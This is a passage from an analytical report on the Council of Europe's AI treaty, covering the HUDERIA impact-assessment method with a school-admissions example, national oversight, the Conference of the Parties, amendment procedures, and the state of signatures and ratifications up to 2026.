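The method that the Council of Europe eventually adopted, the *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), keeps similar variables but has no numerical scales. The authority or project team chooses whether to combine the variables quantitatively, qualitatively or with a mix of the two. The adopted method also omits the proposal's last stage, an "assurance case", in which the team would have used evidence to argue that the system met its goals.

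### Its legal status

The CAI, which negotiated the treaty, adopted the HUDERIA methodology on 28 November 2024 as a "legally non-binding sui generis tool", according to the Council of Europe's meeting record. In November 2025 it adopted a first set of supporting materials on the same basis. According to the Council's booklet and website, the Committee of Ministers approved both. However, the Council of Europe's *Decisions CM/Del/Dec(2026)1551/10.4* (2026), the formal record for the supporting materials, records only that the ministers' deputies "took note of" them, which does not amount to endorsing their contents.

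The booklet says that HUDERIA is neither mandatory nor an aid to interpreting the treaty, and that it is "not a means for implementing" it. A government therefore cannot prove that it complies with Article 16 just by completing a HUDERIA assessment, and it does not breach the treaty by using another method. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* (2026), a news item about an expert meeting, describes the method as supporting the treaty's implementation, which is true only in the loose sense that it may help.

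### An example: school admissions

Suppose a city has too few places at its most popular secondary schools. It plans to use a model that predicts how well each applicant would do at each school and ranks the applicants accordingly. Officials will make the offers. The developers will train the model on ten years of admissions records and exam results.

HUDERIA has four elements, and users may change their order or use only some of them. Context-based risk analysis, or COBRA, normally comes first. The city would assemble a team with legal, educational and technical expertise. The team would record the system's purpose, what data it uses, whom it might affect and who is responsible for each part of the work.

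It would then look for risk factors, meaning conditions that make harm more likely without necessarily causing it. The COBRA materials group these under three headings:

- The application context includes the sector and the people affected. Education is a high-impact area, the system affects children, and past admissions may reflect discrimination.
- The design and development context includes the data and the model. A home address may act as a proxy for ethnicity or income, and children who have recently arrived in the country may barely appear in the records.
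- The deployment context includes safeguards in daily use, such as whether officials have enough training to question a ranking.

Next, the team identifies which rights the possible harm would affect, here mainly education, privacy and freedom from discrimination. It then decides how much further assessment the system needs, a step called triage. At this point it also considers the "zero questions" about whether to build the system at all. One is whether an existing process could solve the problem better. The city could hold a lottery or give priority to children who live nearest. Distance favours families who can afford a home near a good school, but parents can at least understand the rule and check how the city applied it. The city should stop here unless the model would be clearly better than these alternatives.

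If it goes ahead, it can use the second element, stakeholder engagement, to hear from the people most at risk and least able to influence the design, perhaps the families of disabled children and of recent migrants. Team members also reflect on how their own backgrounds limit what they notice. If their children all attend the popular schools, they may not think of a parent who cannot read the application form. They then set aims for the consultation and choose a suitable format, perhaps interviews with an interpreter instead of an online survey.

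The third element is a detailed assessment of each harm. Take the risk that the model ranks recent migrants too low:

- **Scale** is the seriousness of the harm. Losing a place could affect a child's exam results and later education.
- **Scope** covers how many people the harm affects and for how long. If the city retrains the model on its own decisions, the error could spread to later applicants.
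- **Reversibility** is how far the city could put things right. It could correct a mistake much more easily before term starts than two years later.
- **Probability** is how likely the harm is. The team could run the model on earlier applicants, but it would have exam results only from the schools they actually attended, so the estimate would be rough.

HUDERIA gives no formula for converting these findings into a risk level, so the team would have to justify the level in words or devise its own scale.

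Finally, the team draws up a mitigation plan, which ranks responses in order of preference: avoid, mitigate, restore and compensate. The city might try to avoid the harm by removing home addresses from the data, although a child's primary school could reveal much the same information. It could mitigate any remaining harm by having trained officials review the rankings of children with short records. If the city had wrongly rejected a child, it should give the child the place or, if that were impossible, it could pay for tutoring. The team would repeat the assessment over the system's life, for example if a new housing estate changed who applied.

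The main weakness is that the city's own team makes most of these judgements. During triage it can decide that the impacts are insignificant or unlikely and skip the remaining steps. The 2021 thresholds would have made that decision easier to challenge, though the team would still have chosen the scores. Leaving out the numbers is defensible, since any figure for a child's lost schooling would be somewhat arbitrary. But it makes an outside check more important, and the guidance cannot require one because it has no legal force.

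### Trials and tools in 2025 and 2026

Before the method existed in its present form, ECNL and the research institute Data & Society warned that the Council would need to do significant work to develop and test a workable version. That work was still incomplete in the April 2026 edition, which had detailed materials only for COBRA. CDNET, the committee that succeeded the CAI, was to develop the materials on stakeholder engagement and on roles and responsibilities in 2026.

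The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2025), from the CAI's last plenary, describes several HUDERIA trials and training events. About 90 people, including staff of justice ministries, data protection authorities and security services, attended a "HUDERIA Academy" in Strasbourg in June 2025. Participants in a September workshop in Bucharest applied the method to a cybercrime scenario. Ukraine's digital ministry tried it in a regulatory sandbox for AI and blockchain start-ups, and told the committee that regulators learned from the sandbox what difficulties companies faced. The report does not record whether using HUDERIA changed any of the start-ups' systems.

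After invited experts outlined an online tool, the Council's secretariat also proposed a feasibility study for putting HUDERIA into practice. Experts discussed the tool again in February 2026, along with an assessment of what companies need from it. The Council's internal oversight directorate has begun to evaluate all of the organisation's AI work, which may show whether HUDERIA is worth the effort.

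A more detailed trial took place in South Korea, which did not take part in the treaty negotiations. In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) assessed a tool that explains a person's genetic risk of type 2 diabetes by showing which genes contribute most to the score. Their team of medical, legal, ethical and technical experts used COBRA alongside Z-Inspection, another method for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy. They found that HUDERIA provided a structured way to map the legal issues. However, AI-generated answers were not a final assessment, and experts still had to use their judgement.

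The trial is useful evidence that outsiders can apply the method, but it is not fully independent, because a Council of Europe administrator who worked with the committee behind HUDERIA co-wrote the paper. The team also examined the tool at an early design stage, so the trial shows little about how well the method deals with harm once a system is in use.

### National oversight under Article 26

Article 26 requires each Party to establish or designate at least one effective mechanism to oversee its compliance with the treaty, which is separate from the oversight of AI systems covered by Article 8. In some of the treaty's firmest wording, each Party "shall ensure" that these mechanisms act "independently and impartially" and have the powers, expertise and resources they need.

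A Party can assign supervision to a data protection authority, an equality body or a national human rights institution instead of creating an AI regulator. It can also divide the work among several bodies, provided that it takes practicable steps to help them cooperate. According to the explanatory report, the expertise they need includes human rights as well as technical knowledge. The same bodies may also handle the complaints that Article 14 allows people to make.

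A Party's declaration on private actors does not release it from the oversight duty in Article 26, because that article lies outside Chapters II to VI. A country that chose "other appropriate measures" for companies would still need a body to check that it was taking them. But these bodies oversee the treaty's obligations "as given effect by the Parties", so in practice they will mostly apply national law. Even a well-funded regulator will have little to enforce if its government has implemented Article 16 through a vague circular.

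It is also unclear how independent the bodies must be. The drafters wanted "a sufficient degree of distance" from the relevant parts of the executive and legislature, but accepted that this could include oversight functions "embedded within particular government bodies" that assess or supervise AI. The objection is that a unit inside a ministry usually depends on it for budget and staff careers, and may hesitate to find fault with a system the minister has promoted. This matters particularly because the treaty's duties are strictest for governments' own use of AI.

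The drafters answer that legal systems differ and can achieve functional independence in different ways. They have a point, since a small country may not be able to staff a separate regulator, and officials inside government may have better access to the systems and understand them better. Differences between legal systems justify different institutions, but the treaty's independence requirement applies equally to a supervisory unit embedded in government.

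In the school-admissions example, an audit team that reported to the education director who bought the system should not qualify. A unit in the national education ministry might qualify if the law protected its head from dismissal, guaranteed its budget and let it publish findings without the minister's permission. The treaty does not list such safeguards, so each Party will initially judge for itself whether its arrangements are independent enough.

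## Follow-up, later instruments and ratification since September 2024

National supervisors check a Party's compliance within the country. Internationally, the other Parties check it through the Conference of the Parties, a body of government representatives that can't meet until the treaty is in force.

### The powers of the Conference

Under Article 23 of the Council of Europe's treaty, the Parties must consult periodically, and the Conference can:

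- identify problems in applying the treaty, including any that arise from the declarations on private actors
- recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty
- exchange information on new laws, policies and technology, and hold public hearings
- help Parties to settle disputes
- consider additions to the treaty and propose amendments

The recommendations are not binding. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, they express a joint opinion that Parties should take into account in good faith. Issuing them may still prove the most useful of the Conference's powers, because the treaty leaves so many terms undefined. For example, the Conference could say in a recommendation that an official's signature doesn't settle whether an AI system "substantially informed" a decision. The woman whose benefits the city cut could cite that recommendation against the city, although a national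 court would be free to disagree with it.

The Conference has no power to penalise a Party for breaching the treaty. Individuals cannot complain to it, and the treaty creates no court. Article 23(8) comes closest to a sanction. It allows the Conference to restrict the participation of a Party that has lost its Council of Europe membership over a serious violation of the organisation's principles, as Russia did in 2022. A similar rule covers non-members with which the Committee of Ministers has cut relations, and neither rule depends on how the country uses AI.

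The treaty and its explanatory report differ on who can call a meeting of the Conference of the Parties. Under Article 23(3), the Secretary General convenes the Conference "whenever necessary", and must "in any case" do so if most of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers request it. Paragraph 131 of the explanatory report also says that the Secretary General will convene it as appropriate, but adds that this can happen "only" at the request of a majority or of the Committee. The treaty should prevail, since the explanatory report is not authoritative, and "in any case" would make little sense if the Secretary General could act only on request. The difference would matter if most Parties shared a problem and preferred not to discuss it.

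### Reports, co-operation and disputes

Article 24 requires each Party to report to the Conference within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that. The report must describe what the Party has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and to address the risks from companies. The treaty does not require Parties to publish their reports or let anyone verify them. The Conference will decide the format and process for reporting, so its rules of procedure could add both requirements.

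Those rules need consensus, which the drafters define as the absence of sustained objection, so a single determined government could keep the reporting rules weak. But the drafters insisted that the rules must ensure effective follow-up. They also encouraged the Parties to invite signatories that haven't ratified to share information, which could be useful if the United States or Japan remained outside for years.

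Under Article 25, Parties must co-operate and, "as appropriate", exchange information about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that have arisen in research. Article 3 exempts this duty from the treaty's exclusion for research on unreleased systems. A government that learned of a dangerous failure in a closed test might therefore have to tell the other Parties, even if the rest of the treaty did not cover the test. However, "as appropriate" gives it considerable discretion not to. Article 25 also encourages Parties to help other countries act consistently with the treaty and join it, though the drafters noted that this help need not be financial.

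If two Parties disagree about the treaty, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. They could agree to go to arbitration or an international court, but neither could force the other to. If both consent, they can also turn to the Conference, whose role would be purely consultative. Such disputes may be rare, because a government has little to gain from complaining about how another country's agencies treat that country's own residents.

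### Is peer review enough?

ECNL's objection that imprecise duties are hard to enforce is stronger here, because nobody outside a country has the power to enforce them. Other Council of Europe treaties have stronger follow-up. For example, under its convention on violence against women, a group of independent experts visits countries and publishes evaluations. The AI treaty creates no such group. Under Article 23(6), the Conference may only propose to the Committee of Ministers ways to bring in expertise.

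The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe argued for peer review in its opinion *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), which it adopted before ministers approved the treaty. The Assembly expected reporting and "peer pressure" to bring progress over time, including in non-member states that chose not to apply the treaty's chapters to companies. It asked the Conference to properly review how every Party dealt with private actors. It also proposed an article inviting national parliaments to take part in the follow-up and the Assembly to take stock regularly, but the adopted treaty does not include it.

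Peer pressure can work on a government that cares about its standing with the other Parties, if they can compare its report with their own and with civil society groups' findings. A court or complaints procedure would probably also have put off some of the non-European states that the negotiators wanted to attract. But the case for relying on peer pressure is weakest for those states. They are outside the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights, so the Conference would matter more there, and a Party that disliked the Conference's criticism could leave the treaty on about three months' notice under Article 35.

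### Amendments and protocols

The treaty's preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues. The negotiators' mandate, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, had been more explicit, mentioning additional binding or non-binding instruments on the use of AI in particular sectors. The Assembly thought the treaty's general wording made such additions necessary and offered to help prepare them.

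The treaty is difficult to amend because every Party must accept the change. Under Article 28, a Party, the Committee of Ministers or the Conference of the Parties can propose an amendment. The Conference gives its opinion on any proposal it did not make itself, and the Committee decides whether to approve the text. An approved amendment takes effect thirty days after the last Party accepts it. A non-European Party has no seat on the Committee, but it can block any amendment by withholding acceptance. The drafters intended this procedure mainly for minor procedural and technical changes. They expected major changes to be made through amending protocols, which are separate treaties that revise an earlier one.

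No article of the AI treaty sets out how to adopt a protocol. Its Conference of the Parties can only consider "possible supplementation", and the Committee of Ministers would normally adopt the new text. The 1992 UN climate convention, by contrast, expressly allows its Conference of the Parties to adopt protocols, a power it used for the Kyoto Protocol in 1997.

The Convention has no procedure for protocols, but governments can still supplement it by concluding another treaty. The Council of Europe's 2001 Cybercrime Convention also lacks such a procedure and refers to supplementation in almost the same words, yet governments have added two protocols to it. Both are additional protocols, which bind only the states that ratify them. Parties that wanted binding rules on AI in policing could do the same without persuading everyone else. An amending protocol is harder because it changes what existing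 Parties have already accepted. The protocol to modernise the Council's data protection convention was still not in force six years after it opened for signature in 2018.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's later texts call for action on AI but do not propose a protocol to the treaty. In *Artificial intelligence and migration* (2025), the Assembly asked the Committee of Ministers for a recommendation, which would not be binding. In *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution adopted in June, it asked states to consider a moratorium on developing "super AI" that would surpass human abilities. It also asked them to consider a new multilateral body to oversee AI. The resolution welcomed a feasibility study on a possible legal instrument against foreign information manipulation, but such an instrument need not be a protocol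 to the AI treaty.

The additions so far are non-binding. They include HUDERIA and a recommendation on AI and education, which the Council of Europe announced on its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* page in September 2026. Starting with non-binding instruments is sensible, because a protocol to a treaty that isn't in force would have little to build on.

### Signatures and the first ratification

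Ten signatories signed in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. The others followed slowly:

| Period | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | The ten above | 10 |
| November 2024 | Montenegro | 11 |
| 2025 | Canada, Japan, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine, Uruguay, Bosnia and Herzegovina | 18 |
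| January to October 2026 | Armenia, North Macedonia, Albania | 21 |

Six of the eleven non-European states that took part in the negotiations had not signed by 23 October 2026: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru.

In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU ratify the convention. Ratification needs the consent of the European Parliament, which can accept or reject the text but not change it. The Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The roll call published by HowTheyVote, a website that tracks the Parliament's votes, shows that no member of the centre-right, socialist, liberal or green groups voted against. Most of the votes against came from two far-right groups, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations, while most of the European Conservatives and Reformists abstained.

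EU governments approved ratification of the treaty on 21 April (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080*, 2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May at a ministerial session in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

Article 30 requires five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not itself a member, although all 27 of its countries are. Four more ratifications are still needed, three of them from Council of Europe members. The fourth could come from a non-member such as Japan.

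### Can EU countries ratify separately?

EU law is the reason none of the 27 EU countries has signed the treaty. The European Commission argued in its *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) that the treaty largely overlaps with the AI Act and could affect how the Act works. Under the EU's founding treaties, this gives the Union exclusive power to conclude the agreement, so "only the Union should become a party". On this view, France or Germany could ratify only if the EU empowered it to. If the EU concludes the treaty, its member states will also be bound by it under EU law.

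The AI treaty does not stop EU member states from becoming Parties. Article 27(2) refers to "Parties which are members of the European Union". They remain bound by the treaty but must apply EU rules in their relations with one another, without prejudice to the treaty's purpose or its full application with other Parties. The same applies to other Parties that are bound by EU rules, as Norway would be through its participation in the EU's single market.

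The EU's exclusive competence makes entry into force harder because the three necessary ratifications must come from the Council's 19 member states outside the EU. Fifteen of these have signed, all except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

It also creates a problem over votes. The Commission said that the EU would seek 27 votes in the Conference, one for each of its member states. If the treaty started with five Parties, and each of the others had one vote, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes. The other four would probably object, since the explanatory report promises "equal participation of all Parties" in decisions. Any of them could block the arrangement, because the rules of procedure must be adopted by consensus. The Commission's fallback was to propose that the EU empower its member states to join alongside it. A dispute over voting could therefore lead to 27 more Parties, but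 it could also delay the rules on reporting.

### The EU and the AI Act's timetable

The EU's declaration relies mainly on the AI Act to carry out the treaty. *Council of Europe AI Convention* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that two European Parliament committees considered the treaty compatible with the Act despite the difficulties of applying it. Carrying out the treaty through the Act is harder than establishing that the two are compatible, because many of the Act's duties take effect in stages.

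Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, the rules for most high-risk uses, such as recruitment and access to public benefits, were to apply from August 2026. The rules for AI built into regulated products were to follow a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The treaty has no transition period, so with this delay the EU could become bound by it before the high-risk rules, the main part of its implementing law, applied.

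This would not automatically put the EU in breach, because the treaty accepts existing measures and EU laws on data protection and discrimination already cover some of the same ground. But those laws do not require all the risk management and documentation that the AI Act does for high-risk systems. A law that does not yet apply also hardly counts as a measure "to ensure" compliance. The gap would matter most for public authorities, because every Party must apply the treaty to them in full from the first day.

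### Plans in Norway, Switzerland, the UK and the US

Norway's declaration on private actors set no date for ratification. Norway is preparing to adopt the EU's AI Act as a member of the European Economic Area, which extends the EU's single market to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The Act would give all three countries much of the law they need to carry out the treaty. All three have signed the treaty, and by ratifying it they could meet the requirement for ratification by three Council of Europe member states.

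In February 2025 Switzerland's government decided to ratify the treaty and asked the justice ministry to prepare a draft law for consultation by the end of 2026. Parliament must then approve it, and voters could demand a referendum, so ratification before 2028 seems unlikely.

When the **United Kingdom** signed the treaty, its government said it would strengthen existing laws after ratifying it. Before ratifying, the government must lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days. The treaty is flexible enough that the UK could ratify it without a general AI law, although ECNL wanted the UK to have both the treaty and such a law.

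The **United States** is the least likely of the four to ratify soon. The Biden administration signed the convention, but President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025 and has since favoured lighter regulation. If submitted to the Senate as a treaty, the convention would need a two-thirds majority.

The treaty permits only one reservation, which is available to federal countries such as the United States, Canada and Switzerland. Under Article 33, they can limit their obligations to fit the division of powers between central and regional government, as long as the treaty applies to the central government. For matters the constitution leaves to the regions, the central government must recommend the treaty's provisions to them and encourage them to act. If the United States used this reservation, a state agency running a benefits system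 might not have the duties that a federal agency would.

Countries that did not take part in the negotiations, such as South Korea, cannot join until the treaty enters into force. Under Article 31, the Committee of Ministers can then invite them if every existing Party agrees.

### How the deadlines would work

The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month period that starts with the fifth necessary ratification. Some websites wrongly state that it took effect in November 2025, six months before the first ratification.

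If the last of the four missing ratifications came on 15 December 2026, the three months would end on 15 March 2027 and the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027. The Conference would have to adopt its rules of procedure by 1 April 2028, and the first five Parties would have to submit their reports by 1 April 2029. If the Conference took the whole year to agree on its rules, Parties would have only a year left to prepare reports in the required format. The EU's report would be due after both postponed AI Act dates, so it could describe high-risk rules already in operation, but it should also explain what protected people before those rules applied.

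A country that ratified later would have its own timetable. If Switzerland deposited its ratification on 10 June 2028, the treaty would bind it from 1 October 2028, and its first report would be due by 1 October 2030.
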